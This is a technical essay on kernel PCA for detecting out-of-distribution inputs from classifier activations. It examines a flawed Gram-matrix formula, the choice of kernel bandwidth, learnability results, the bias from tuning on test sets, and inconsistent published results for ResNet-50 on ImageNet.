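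The two routes are equivalent. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n centred mapped points. The explicit route finds the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which is n times the covariance matrix, and the Gram route finds those of XXᵀ, which is K̃. These two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If a is a unit eigenvector of XXᵀ with non-zero eigenvalue ℓ, then Xᵀa/√ℓ is a unit eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. This is the direction v derived above.

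If the kernel is the plain inner product, Φ changes nothing, and kernel PCA should give the same error as ordinary PCA. We can check this with the earlier example, which had training points (9, 9), (1, 1), (6, 4) and (4, 6) and the new input (8, 7). The centred Gram matrix is 4 × 4 and has eigenvalues 64, 4, 0 and 0. Dividing by the number of training points gives variances of 16 and 1, as before. The new input's squared distance to the mean is 13, and its squared projection onto the first principal component is 12.5. The error is therefore √(13 − 12.5) = 0.71, the same as from the covariance matrix.

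The routes agree in this way only if they use the same feature map, training points and number of components, and both centre the data. This is easy to arrange with the cosine kernel, because its feature map is exact. With random Fourier features, the explicit route performs exact kernel PCA for the kernel those features produce, which differs slightly from the Gaussian kernel. The result approaches the Gaussian one as the number of features grows.

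The Gram and explicit routes differ in how much memory and computation they need. The Gram matrix for ImageNet-1K would have 1,281,167 rows and about 1.6 trillion entries, or 6.6 terabytes at four bytes each. On the same data, Fang and colleagues' MobileNet version of CoRP uses 2,560 random functions, so its covariance matrix has about 6.6 million entries. To score a new input, the Gram route compares it with every training point, whereas the explicit route only computes Φ(z) and projects it. The Gram route needs less memory and computation when there are fewer training points than mapped coordinates, and it is the only exact route when the number of coordinates is infinite.

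### A faulty kernel-matrix formula

Both papers by Fang and colleagues also include a formula for computing the score from the Gram matrix. They begin with a correct result, which is that the reconstruction error equals the length of the centred point's projection onto the discarded directions. From this they move to their Proposition 2, which gives the error as

‖Aᵀk_z‖.

Here k_z lists the kernel values between the new point and the training points, and the columns of A are the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix K with the smallest eigenvalues. The first paper proves the result about discarded directions but not Proposition 2. Fang and colleagues call the formula exact in the longer paper. Their proof again derives the result about discarded directions, then moves to the Gram matrix by appealing to how kernel PCA usually reduces dimension.

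That last step fails. To see why, leave centring aside for a moment, and let u_j and ℓ_j be the unit eigenvectors and non-zero eigenvalues of K. The projection of Φ(z) onto direction j is u_j·k_z/√ℓ_j, by the same argument as before. The squared error is therefore

[k(z, z) − Σ_all (u_j·k_z)²/ℓ_j] + Σ_discarded (u_j·k_z)²/ℓ_j.

The expression in square brackets is the squared length of whatever part of Φ(z) lies outside the span of the mapped training points. No eigenvector of K can represent that part, because each one corresponds to a weighted sum of training points. The square of the printed formula is only

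Σ_discarded (u_j·k_z)².

It has lost the part outside the span and the division by ℓ_j, and it uses K and k_z without centring them.

In the two-point example, the uncentred Gram matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. If A contains the second eigenvector, the printed formula gives |k₁ − k₂|/√2. The next table compares this with the correct error, this time unsquared, and shows how the result changes as we restore the missing pieces.

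| New point | Correct error | Formula as printed | With division by ℓ_j | With the part outside the span as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a training point | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Far away | 1.32 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

As printed, the formula makes the far point look perfectly normal and the training points look the most unusual. Dividing by the eigenvalues does not correct this for the far point. Its error becomes large only when we add back the part outside the span, and centring then gives the correct values. The same problem arises with more than two points. Every Gaussian kernel value is close to zero far from all the training data, so k_z is close to the zero vector, and so is its projection onto any set of eigenvectors.

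On real activations, the size of the error depends on the kernel. With the cosine kernel, every input lies within the span of the training data if the training activations vary in every dimension, which is plausible for 5,000 images and 512 activations. The printed formula then wrongly multiplies the squared projection onto each discarded direction by that direction's eigenvalue ℓ_j. This gives very little weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary, although a large deviation there is strong evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

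With the Gaussian kernel, a new point always has a part outside the span unless it coincides with a training point, and the formula drops that part. CoRP's version of the kernel is less prone to the extreme case in the table. It first scales activations to length one, and since activations from ReLU units are never negative, the squared distance between two scaled vectors cannot exceed 2. No kernel value can fall below exp(−2γ), so k_z never reaches zero. How much dropping the part outside the span harms the ranking depends on γ and the data.

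### Do explicit maps really detect better?

Fang and colleagues used the formula to compare the two routes. They drew 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, along with 1,000 test images and a sample from the OOD sets, and computed the average FPR95 of the kernel-matrix versions of CoP and CoRP. They varied the number of components by changing the explained-variance ratio of K. The kernel-matrix versions did worse than the best results from the explicit maps, and they concluded that explicit maps are more effective as well as faster.

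The conclusion about speed is sound, but the conclusion about effectiveness cannot be right for CoP. CoP's feature map is exact, so the two routes must give identical errors when they use the same images and the same components. A gap between them means that something else differed, most likely the formula. The explained-variance ratio may add to the confusion, because without centring it counts the mean as variance. In the two-point example, the first eigenvector of K accounts for 75% of the total, but it corresponds to the direction of the mean, and all the variation around the mean is along the second.

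For CoRP the routes can differ, since random Fourier features only approximate the Gaussian kernel. But Fang and colleagues found that CoRP improves as the number of random functions grows, and they attribute this to a closer approximation of the true kernel. If they are right, the true kernel should do at least about as well as the approximation.

The experiment may have used a different formula from the printed one. The instructions that Fang and colleagues published with their code cover only the explicit maps, so they do not show which formula the experiment used. In the longer paper, Fang and colleagues compare the errors from two approximations with those from "exact" kernel PCA, defined by the same formula, and report only a marginal gap. This hints at a different formula, because the missing division by ℓ_j would alone change the scale of the "exact" errors. If they did compute those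 errors as printed, the small gap is not evidence that the approximations are accurate.

Repeating the CIFAR-10 comparison with Hoffmann's formula would take little compute, since a Gram matrix for 5,000 images has only 25 million entries. The outcome would not affect the main results for CoP and CoRP, because Fang and colleagues computed those with explicit maps and proper centring, and used the correct error for the map they chose.

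## Why is choosing the kernel the hard part?

Once we have a kernel, the rest of the method is linear algebra. The kernel fixes the distances between mapped points, and the reconstruction error depends only on those distances, so whether an input counts as unusual depends on the kernel. The training data are of limited help in choosing one, because kernels that fit them equally well can give very different reconstruction errors for new inputs.

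### Equal fit, opposite verdicts

Suppose a toy network gives four training inputs the activations (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The cosine kernel divides each vector by its length, but these vectors already have length one, so it leaves them unchanged. Ordinary PCA and kernel PCA with the cosine kernel therefore give the same Gram matrix, principal directions, explained variance and training errors.

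The mean is (0.6, 0.6), and the leading direction, (1, −1)/√2, accounts for 93% of the variance. If we keep only that direction, every training point has an error of 0.141, so we might set the threshold at 0.145. The table shows the errors of two new inputs.

| New input | Error with activations unchanged | Error after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 1.8) | 2.12 | 0.141 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0.151 |

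Ordinary PCA flags the first input and accepts the second, while the cosine kernel does the opposite. The right choice depends on whether unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in length or in direction, and the four training points contain no information about that.

Real activations vary in length, so these two maps would not agree on real training data. But for any feature map Φ, we can build another that does agree with it on the training data. The new map adds one coordinate, g(z), where g is zero at every training point. The training points have zero mean and zero variance along this coordinate, so the kept directions and the training errors stay the same. The squared error of a new input rises by exactly g(z)², so by choosing g we can rank any finite set of new inputs by error in any order.

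Nobody would pick such a g on purpose, and held-out in-distribution images would reveal a g that is large on familiar inputs. But those images give no information about g where familiar inputs never fall, which is where a detector has to work. Preferring one kernel to another therefore partly means assuming what OOD inputs look like.

### What the learnability theorems add

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove general versions of this point in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. (The first author is Zhen Fang, not the Kun Fang of the kernel PCA papers.) They consider a set of situations, each pairing an in-distribution with an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable if some algorithm that sees only in-distribution samples gets close to the best available detector in every situation as the sample grows, at a single rate that holds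 for all of them.

Without restrictions on the situations, detection is not learnable, because the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data may overlap. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable under mild conditions if the detectors come from a class of limited complexity, as those built from ordinary neural networks do. For fully connected networks, it becomes learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC and conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

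They also give a condition that is necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many possible in-distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each in-distribution, a single detector must be close to the best one available against every OOD distribution that might be paired with it. The toy example violates this condition if the only detectors are the two in the table and the OOD inputs might resemble either (2.4, 1.8) or (0.6, 0.6). Each detector is perfect in one case and useless in the other, and we could not tell from more training data which case we are in.

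These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that detectors must fail on a given benchmark. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by letting the required sample size depend on the distributions, instead of requiring one size for all. Under this weaker requirement, detection is learnable if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates the familiar and unfamiliar regions. Knowing only that the regions do not overlap is not enough, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample.

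Their algorithm accepts an input if no pair of distributions that fits the sample would make that input OOD. With a gap of τ, it accepts everything within τ of a training point, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed radius. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if the familiar region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the in-distribution has a density. In that case, the algorithm accepts everything in the convex hull of the training points.

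The two assumptions can conflict. If the training activations are spread around a circle of radius 1, a detector that assumes a gap of τ = 0.5 rejects the centre because it is at distance 1 from every training point, but a detector that assumes convexity accepts it with certainty.

The gap assumption also depends on how we measure distance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the gap may exist among the activations of a suitably trained network, but we could measure distance between the raw activations, after scaling them, or after applying a further feature map. Choosing a kernel means choosing among these options, so the theorem gives conditions under which a good choice will succeed but no method for finding one.

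### Why the usual criteria fail

The standard way to choose a kernel for classification is cross-validation, which means training with each candidate on part of the labelled data and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the rest. Doing this for out-of-distribution detection would require both familiar and unfamiliar examples, but the training set contains only familiar ones. *Kernel Outlier Detection* (Dağıdır, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2025) points out that outlier detection without labels has no response variable to predict, so ordinary cross-validation does not apply.

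Reconstruction error on familiar data is a poor criterion for choosing a kernel, because errors under different kernels are in different units. Multiplying a kernel by 4, for example, doubles every error without changing how the inputs rank. Also, a feature map that sends every input to the same point has zero error on every input, familiar or not. The Gaussian kernel comes close to this when γ is tiny, so minimising the error over γ would drive γ towards zero.

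We can remove the units by dividing by the total variance, which turns the criterion into the explained-variance ratio. With a fixed number of components, this ratio still tends to favour a small γ, because a wide kernel concentrates the variance in few directions. Another problem is that a detector needs a subspace that reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar inputs badly, and the ratio measures only the first. Plain PCA on ResNet-50 failed despite a ratio of about 90%.

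Fang and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and then rebuilds them, to minimise reconstruction error on familiar data. Its average FPR95 on the ImageNet benchmark was 60.18%, compared with 48.60% for CoRP, which has no such training. They suggest that the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction but does nothing to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

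No single value of the ratio suits every kernel. Fang and colleagues recommend around 90% for CoP. With the cosine-Gaussian kernel on ImageNet, they found that a modest ratio worked best with random Fourier features, but the Nyström approximation, which builds its feature map from selected training points, needed more than 99%.

### The two limits of the bandwidth

Much of the difficulty with the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) is choosing the bandwidth parameter γ. The table gives kernel values for two squared distances.

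| Squared distance | γ = 0.01 | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 400 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | effectively 0 |

A squared distance of 400 is not extreme. The average squared distance between two independent images is twice the average squared length after centring, so Guan and colleagues' estimate for ResNet-50 on ImageNet implies an average squared distance of about 786. With γ = 1, the kernel value at that distance is about 10⁻³⁴¹, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A kernel value of 0.37 at the same distance would require a γ of about 0.0013.

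When γ is very large, every training point has a kernel value of 1 with itself and practically 0 with all others, so the Gram matrix approaches the identity. After centring, its n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues are all equal. No direction then has more variance than any other, and the choice of which components to keep is arbitrary. A new input has kernel values near zero with all n training points, which makes its squared error

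e(z)² ≈ 1 + 1/n,

whether it is familiar or not. With 5,000 training points, every new input would score about 1.0002. The training points themselves have smaller errors, averaging (n − 1 − q)/n when squared if we keep q components. A threshold based on training errors could therefore reject every new input, and one based on other in-distribution images would separate nothing.

Fang and colleagues say that PCA becomes meaningless in this limit. The principal directions do, but in exact arithmetic the errors would still rank inputs by nearest-neighbour distance, because the largest of the tiny kernel values belongs to the nearest training point. In practice, rounding destroys the differences between these values. Approximation does too, because with 4,096 random Fourier features each near-zero kernel value has a random error of about 1/64.

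When γ is very small, the exponential is almost a straight line:

exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) ≈ 1 − γ‖z‖² − γ‖z′‖² + 2γ z·z′.

Centring removes the constant and the two terms that depend on only one of the points. This leaves 2γ times the centred inner product, so the kernel's squared error is about 2γ times that of ordinary PCA. Because this factor is the same for every input, both methods rank the inputs in the same order. Fang and colleagues cite Hoffmann for this limit. On ResNet-50, ordinary PCA is close to chance, so the kernel also performs poorly in this limit.

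A useful γ lies between the two limits, and its value depends on the scale of the activations. If a network's activations were ten times as large, the same detector would need a γ a hundred times smaller. Fang and colleagues therefore advise tuning γ carefully for each in-distribution dataset. In later experiments, they found that the Nyström version was much more sensitive to γ than the version with random features.

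### Bandwidth and the number of components

We cannot tune γ on its own, because the best number of components depends on it. For example, suppose very many training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the new input is at the centre. By symmetry, the centre has no projection onto any of the leading components, so its error stays the same however many we keep. The next table gives squared errors.

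| γ | Centre | Point on the circle, 2 components | Point on the circle, 4 components | Components needed for 99% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.0085 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 24 |

With four components, the centre's squared error is about 60 times that of a familiar point when γ = 0.1, but less than twice as large when γ = 10. The narrower kernel at γ = 10 divides the circle into many small neighbourhoods, too many for four components to capture. Keeping 24 components would restore the contrast.

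The first row also shows an exception to the small-γ limit. The Gaussian kernel can detect the centre, although ordinary PCA with two components cannot. Once the linear part of the error has vanished, the small curved terms that we dropped from the approximation determine the ranking. A wide kernel therefore behaves like ordinary PCA only while the kept components leave some linear error. With more components, it behaves more like a polynomial kernel.

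Testing one parameter while holding the other fixed can be misleading. Fang and colleagues vary γ at a fixed explained-variance ratio, then vary the ratio at a fixed γ. Fixing the ratio is better than fixing the number of components, because it lets the number adjust as γ changes. But varying each parameter separately does not show whether a different pair of values would do better, and searching over pairs requires a measure of success, which requires OOD inputs.

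### Do kernels become linear in high dimension?

El Karoui (2010) proved in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* that, in high dimension and for the random data models he analysed, kernel matrices behave essentially like linear ones. This seems to undermine the whole approach. His matrices have entries f(‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖²/p), where p is the dimension and f is a fixed smooth function. For a Gaussian kernel, this means that γ shrinks in proportion to 1/p, which keeps typical kernel values away from both 0 and 1.

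Choosing the kernel is hard because all distances become nearly equal in high dimension. For two random vectors with p = 2,048 independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, the squared distance divided by p averages 2, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. If the kernel applies f(x) = exp(−x) to this scaled distance, most of its values lie between about 0.12 and 0.15, where the exponential is almost straight. The kernel matrix is then close to a constant plus a multiple of the inner products, with an extra amount on the diagonal, where the distance is zero. Centring removes the constant, and the diagonal term adds the same amount to every eigenvalue without changing the eigenvectors, so kernel PCA finds much the same directions as ordinary PCA.

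Later work shows that the result holds for more than one kernel. *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices* (2012) summarises the version for kernels built on inner products, where f needs to be smooth only near zero. *The spectrum of random kernel matrices* (2012) describes two settings for the theorem, data with independent coordinates and data with a strong concentration property, which roughly means that any smooth function of a data point stays close to its typical value.

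Activations from a trained classifier probably fit these assumptions badly. Training pulls images of the same class together, so distances within a class should be shorter than distances between classes. The variance is also uneven, with 256 of ResNet-50's 2,048 directions holding about 90% of it. If Gaussian data vary equally in D directions, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/D) of its mean, or 3% for 2,048 directions and 47% for nine, the most that ten class means can span. The theorem also assumes that the number of points grows in proportion to the dimension, but ImageNet has about 625 training images for every activation in ResNet-50. With so many points, curvature that would be lost in a smaller sample can affect the leading directions.

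Indirect evidence also suggests that the Gaussian kernel is not essentially linear on scaled activations. If it were, CoRP should detect about as well as CoP, but its average FPR95 on ImageNet is almost ten points lower. El Karoui himself says that the analysis raises questions about how well standard random-matrix models represent real high-dimensional data. Plotting the distances between pairs of training activations would test near-linearity directly. If the distances formed one narrow peak, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth matched to that peak would offer little beyond ordinary PCA.

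### Rules that need no labels

The most common label-free rule sets the bandwidth from the median distance between training points. Dağıdır and colleagues write the Gaussian kernel as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) and set σ² to the median squared distance over all pairs. In the notation used here, γ is 1 divided by twice that median, so a typical pair has a kernel value of 0.61. If the median squared distance for ResNet-50 is close to the average of 786, the rule gives a γ of about 0.0006. The rule adapts to the scale of the activations and keeps the kernel matrix from approaching the identity or becoming almost constant.

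The median rule's weakness is that the typical pair may not be the relevant one. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, 99.9% of pairs come from different classes, so the median measures the spacing between classes rather than the width of any one class. Suppose the squared distance is 4 within a class and 100 between classes. The rule sets γ to 0.005, and two images of the same class get a kernel value of 0.98. An unfamiliar input at a squared distance of 25 from that class, far more than the 4 within it, still gets 0.88. If all distances are nearly equal, the median rule gives a bandwidth at which El Karoui's result predicts linear behaviour.

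Dağıdır and colleagues keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance, a deliberately high figure meant to preserve structure that might reveal outliers. This rule does not automatically carry over to kernel PCA with reconstruction error. Their detector looks for outliers within the kept components, while reconstruction error measures what lies outside them, where only the last 1% of the training variance remains.

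Another approach, pre-image cross-validation, fits kernel PCA to part of the training data, projects the remaining points, and finds an approximate pre-image of each projection. It then selects the kernel whose pre-images are closest to the original activation vectors. Errors are comparable across kernels because each is a distance between activation vectors. But this approach requires solving the pre-image problem, which detection otherwise avoids, and it still rewards faithful reconstruction. It would also penalize the cosine kernel, which cannot recover the original vector because it discards length, even though discarding length is what makes it useful on ResNet-50.

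Some methods that choose their parameters automatically still need labelled outliers. *Localized Kernel Projection Outlyingness* (Tamamori, 2025) combines kernel PCA with clustering, and searches over values of γ from 0.0001 to 10 and over 5 to 30 components. An optimiser tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data that include labelled outliers. These come from the same dataset as the test outliers, so the search tunes the parameters to the kind of outlier in the test set. The validation set can also contain very few outliers. The Glass dataset has 214 points, of which 4.2% are outliers, so after Tamamori's splits only about two outliers are left for choosing the parameters.

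*Kernel PCA for novelty detection* leaves both choices to the user. With two-dimensional data, the user can plot the boundary and see whether it looks sensible, but there is no comparable plot for 2,048 activations.

### Tuning on the test sets

When no label-free rule is reliable, researchers may be tempted to try several settings and keep the one that detects best on the benchmark. Fang and colleagues name hand-picked kernels with "carefully-tuned parameters" as a limitation of their first paper. Both papers plot average detection results on the benchmark's own OOD sets against γ and the explained-variance ratio, and neither describes a separate OOD set for choosing these values. Neither paper states that the reported settings were chosen from these curves, but readers cannot rule it out.

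Tuning on the test sets makes a detector look better than it would be on new data. Part of this bias is luck, since the best of many settings will have benefited from chance. That part is probably small here, because with 10,000 OOD images, an FPR95 of 50% has a standard error of only half a percentage point. More of the bias comes from choosing a kernel that suits the kinds of OOD input in the test sets, and this does not shrink as the sets grow. In the toy example, tuning on inputs like (2.4, 1.8) would select ordinary PCA, which accepts (0.6, 0.6).

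On CIFAR-10, the choice of kernel can depend on the data used for tuning. With a ResNet-18, CoP has an FPR95 of 11.56% on house numbers and CoRP has 20.68%. On the iSUN scenes, CoP has 53.71% and CoRP has 21.49%. Someone who tuned on house numbers alone would choose CoP's cosine kernel and accept more than half of the iSUN scenes as in-distribution.

The bias also distorts comparisons between methods. Tuning on the test sets can improve the results of a kernel detector, which has a kernel, γ, a number of components and approximation settings to choose, but not those of maximum softmax probability, which has no parameters to tune.

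The usual remedy is to choose parameters on separate OOD data, as Zhang and colleagues do, but these validation images are still a guess at what the detector will encounter. For example, if the training images show animals and the validation images show house numbers, the chosen kernel may be poor at detecting an unfamiliar animal. Validation data with both near and far OOD inputs would cover a wider range of cases.

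Existing benchmarks could also provide a rough check without new data. One could hold out each of the four ImageNet OOD sets in turn, tune γ on the rest, and test on the held-out set. SUN and Places should be held out together because both contain scenes. A single published γ would be more credible if the best value changed little between rounds. If it changed a lot, the average FPR95 at the best γ would overstate how well the detector handles an unfamiliar kind of input.

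## How have off-the-shelf kernels performed on raw activations?

Fang and colleagues applied the polynomial, Laplacian and Gaussian kernels to raw activations from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. All three detected OOD inputs badly, and two did no better than chance. But the Gaussian kernel's result is probably due more to a badly chosen bandwidth than to the kernel itself.

### What the three kernels treat as similar

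The polynomial kernel is

k(z, z′) = (z·z′ + c)^d,

where the user chooses the degree d and the constant c. With d = 1 it gives ordinary PCA, because centring removes c. Two vectors count as similar if their inner product is large, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions. With d = 2 and c = 1, for example, the vector (1, 0) has a kernel value of 4 with itself but 121 with (10, 10), a much longer vector that points 45° away.

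The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), depends only on the straight-line distance between two vectors, so no vector is more similar to z than z itself. The Laplacian kernel is

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖₁),

where ‖z − z′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors, activation by activation. Suppose one pair of vectors differs by 4 in a single activation, and another pair differs by 1 in each of 16 activations. The straight-line distance is 4 for both pairs, so the Gaussian kernel treats them alike. The absolute differences add up to 4 and 16, so with γ = 0.1 the Laplacian kernel gives the first pair 0.67 and the second 0.20.

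None of the three kernels removes differences in length, which seem to make ordinary PCA fail on this network. The polynomial kernel could even magnify them. By Guan and colleagues' estimates, ImageNet's average squared length after centring is about 17% greater than SUN's. If the uncentred squared lengths differed by the same proportion, a degree-3 kernel with c = 0 would increase the difference to 61%, because it cubes them.

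### Results with two kinds of feature map

With over a million training images, all three kernels need an approximate feature map. The polynomial kernel has an exact map, but even at degree 2 it would turn 2,048 activations into about two million coordinates. The first paper uses random Fourier features for the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. For the polynomial kernel, it uses Tensor Sketch, which randomly compresses the coordinates of the exact map. The longer paper by Fang and colleagues adds the Nyström approximation, which uses selected training points called landmarks.

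The table gives AUROC on each OOD set, followed by the average AUROC and FPR95, all in percent. It leaves out the Gaussian kernel with the Nyström map because its published figures contradict each other.

| Kernel and map | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PCA) | 52.01 | 44.86 | 45.19 | 87.77 | 57.46 | 84.41 |
| Polynomial, random | 53.07 | 42.84 | 45.02 | 47.96 | 47.22 | 96.91 |
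| Laplacian, random | 50.25 | 50.29 | 49.80 | 50.34 | 50.17 | 94.82 |
| Gaussian, random | 50.83 | 50.33 | 50.46 | 50.80 | 50.60 | 94.88 |
| Polynomial, Nyström | 62.45 | 56.71 | 52.75 | 86.68 | 64.65 | 86.33 |
| Laplacian, Nyström | 34.05 | 39.76 | 35.02 | 46.07 | 38.72 | 81.41 |

With random maps, the Laplacian and Gaussian kernels have AUROCs within one point of 50% on every set, about the same as a score that ignored the input. If the test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the AUROC of such a score would have a standard error of about 0.3 points on a set of 10,000 OOD images. The Laplacian AUROCs are all within one standard error of 50%. The Gaussian AUROCs are one to three standard errors above it, so the Gaussian score may contain some information, but far too little to be useful.

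Both kernels do worse on average than ordinary PCA, but only because of Textures, the one set on which PCA works.

With a random map, the polynomial kernel's AUROCs on iNaturalist, SUN and Places are within about two points of ordinary PCA's. Like PCA, it falls below 50% on SUN and Places, which means it tends to score out-of-distribution images as more typical than in-distribution ones. On Textures, its AUROC is 47.96%, compared with 87.77% for PCA. Replacing the random map with the Nyström map raises this to 86.68%, so the random compression probably caused the loss.

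The polynomial kernel with the Nyström map has the best AUROC in the table. It beats PCA by 8 to 12 points on the three sets where PCA fails, which we would not expect if it magnified the differences in length. The first paper doesn't give c or d, though, so we cannot tell how much magnification to expect. The kernel is still a poor detector, because at the usual threshold it accepts at least 92% of the images from each of those three sets, and its average FPR95 is two points worse than PCA's.

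The Laplacian kernel with the Nyström map has an FPR95 better than chance but an AUROC worse than chance. This can happen if a minority of OOD images score very low while most of the others score higher than typical ImageNet images. Reversing the score would raise the average AUROC to 61%, but nobody would know to do this without seeing OOD data.

### The Gaussian row that cannot be right

Fang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 38.15% and an average AUROC of 35.44% for the Gaussian kernel with the Nyström map. These figures cannot both be correct, because the FPR95 would make it one of the better detectors on this benchmark, while the AUROC would make it much worse than guessing.

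To see why, let f be the FPR95 as a fraction. At the threshold, 95% of in-distribution inputs score at or above the line, and a share 1 − f of OOD inputs score below it. If we draw one input of each kind at random, the probability that the in-distribution input is above the line and the OOD input below it is 0.95 × (1 − f). The in-distribution input has the higher score in every such pair, and AUROC is the probability of exactly that, so

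AUROC ≥ 0.95 × (1 − f).

With f = 0.3815, the minimum is 58.8%. In the next table, the printed AUROC is below the minimum on all four sets. The last column gives the AUROC we would expect if many inputs had tied scores, as explained below.

| OOD set | Printed FPR95 | Lowest possible AUROC | Printed AUROC | AUROC expected with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 34.11 | 62.6 | 37.71 | 37.4 |
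| SUN | 51.44 | 46.1 | 28.39 | 28.8 |
| Places | 42.22 | 54.9 | 33.33 | 33.4 |
| Textures | 24.82 | 71.4 | 42.32 | 42.1 |
| Average | 38.15 | 58.8 | 35.44 | 35.4 |

Accidentally reversed AUROCs would not explain the row. Reversing the 42.32% on Textures gives 57.68%, still well below the minimum of 71.4%. Treating OOD inputs as the positive class would not explain the row either, because the same argument gives the same minimum.

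A possible explanation is that many inputs have the same score and the two measures treat ties differently. AUROC normally counts a tie as half a success, but code for FPR95 may count an OOD input as accepted only if its score is strictly above the threshold. A detector that gave every input the same score would then have an AUROC of 50% and a perfect FPR95 of 0%.

Suppose that 91% of ImageNet test images share the lowest score, and that every OOD image either shares it too or scores higher. The threshold is then the tied score, and the printed FPR95 is the share f of OOD images above it. In-distribution images win all pairs in which only they are above the tie. If they win half of the remaining pairs in which both images are tied or both are above, then

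AUROC = 0.09 × (1 − f) + ½ × 0.91 × (1 − f) + ½ × 0.09 × f = 0.545 − f/2.

This gives the last column of the table, which is within half a point of the reported AUROC on every set. I chose 91% to fit the data, but one number would not normally fit four results so closely.

The ties may come from rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, exp(−x) rounds to zero once x exceeds about 104. Guan and colleagues' estimates imply an average squared distance of 786, at which any γ above 0.13 gives a kernel value of zero. The Nyström map uses only an input's kernel values with the landmarks, so if these are all zero, it sends the input to the origin. All inputs sent there get the same score.

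According to this explanation, 9% of ImageNet images are not part of the tie, compared with 25% of Textures, 34% of iNaturalist, 42% of Places and 51% of SUN. The share is higher for datasets with shorter activation vectors, which makes sense because short vectors tend to lie closer to other points.

This is still conjecture, and it may be wrong, because if most training images also land at the origin, their mean lies close to it, and the tied inputs should have small errors and high scores, not the lowest ones. Another oddity is that the row's four FPR95 values add up to 152.59, the same total as for the cosine-Gaussian kernel with the Nyström map, although no individual value matches. That may be a coincidence, but neither average can be used as evidence about the Gaussian kernel until someone reruns the experiment.

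### Did the kernel fail, or the bandwidth?

Fang and colleagues call the Gaussian kernel's result with random features "a complete failure" and conclude that scaling activations to length one is essential. In an early version of their paper, removing the scaling also raised FPR95 substantially on CIFAR-10. These comparisons support the conclusion only if the Gaussian kernel had a suitable γ both with and without scaling.

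Neither paper indicates that Fang and colleagues retuned γ for raw activations. The first paper describes the raw Gaussian detector only as CoRP without the scaling step. Both papers plot results against γ, but only for scaled activations, and neither gives a γ for raw ones. The instructions published with the code describe only the cosine and cosine-Gaussian kernels and give no value for γ.

If the same γ was used for raw activations, it was far too large. The average squared distance between raw activations is at least 393 times the largest squared distance between scaled ones. With γ = 1, scaled activations have kernel values between 0.14 and 1, but even with γ = 0.1, a typical pair of raw activations has a kernel value of only about 10⁻³⁴. When kernel values are this small, random Fourier features produce almost nothing but noise, which would explain an AUROC of 50%.

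The results also suggest that γ was too large. If it had been too small, the detector should have ranked inputs much as ordinary PCA does, with an AUROC near 88% on Textures, but its AUROC was 50.80%. A kernel with a reasonable bandwidth but an unsuitable measure of similarity would probably not score so close to 50% on all four sets, since their activations differ from ImageNet's in both length and direction. A programming error could produce the same pattern, but an untuned γ is the simpler explanation.

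The Laplacian kernel could have the same problem. It uses the sum of absolute differences between two vectors, which is never smaller than the straight-line distance. When the squared distance is 786, the straight-line distance is about 28, so with γ = 1 the kernel value is below 10⁻¹². The polynomial kernel has no bandwidth, so its poor results need another explanation.

### Would a better bandwidth be enough?

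A smaller γ would probably lift the Gaussian kernel above chance, but there are reasons to doubt that it would match CoRP. One is that unfamiliar images are, on average, closer to the training data than familiar ones. Guan and colleagues estimate that the average squared distance to a random training image is about 786 for a new ImageNet image and about 728 for a SUN image. A very wide kernel responds to average distance, so it would tend to make SUN images look more typical than ImageNet images.

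A narrower kernel could avoid this by giving most weight to the nearest training images, which for a familiar image should come from its own class. The bandwidth would have to be narrow enough to pick out those neighbours without making their kernel values vanish too.

Fang and colleagues note that Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector, which has no bandwidth to tune, performs notably worse when it searches raw activations instead of scaled ones. So differences in length seem to harm distance-based detection even without a badly chosen γ. A well-tuned Gaussian kernel would probably still do worse on raw activations than on scaled ones, but the gap could be much smaller than the 46 points of FPR95 between the published results.

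### What a fair test would report

The most informative control would divide every raw activation vector by the same constant, such as the average length of the training vectors, which is equivalent to dividing γ by the square of that constant. This would bring distances roughly into the range for which Fang and colleagues tuned γ, while keeping the relative differences in length. If detection then recovered, the original failure was mostly due to the overall scale of the activations, whereas if it stayed near chance, the differences in length would be a more likely cause.

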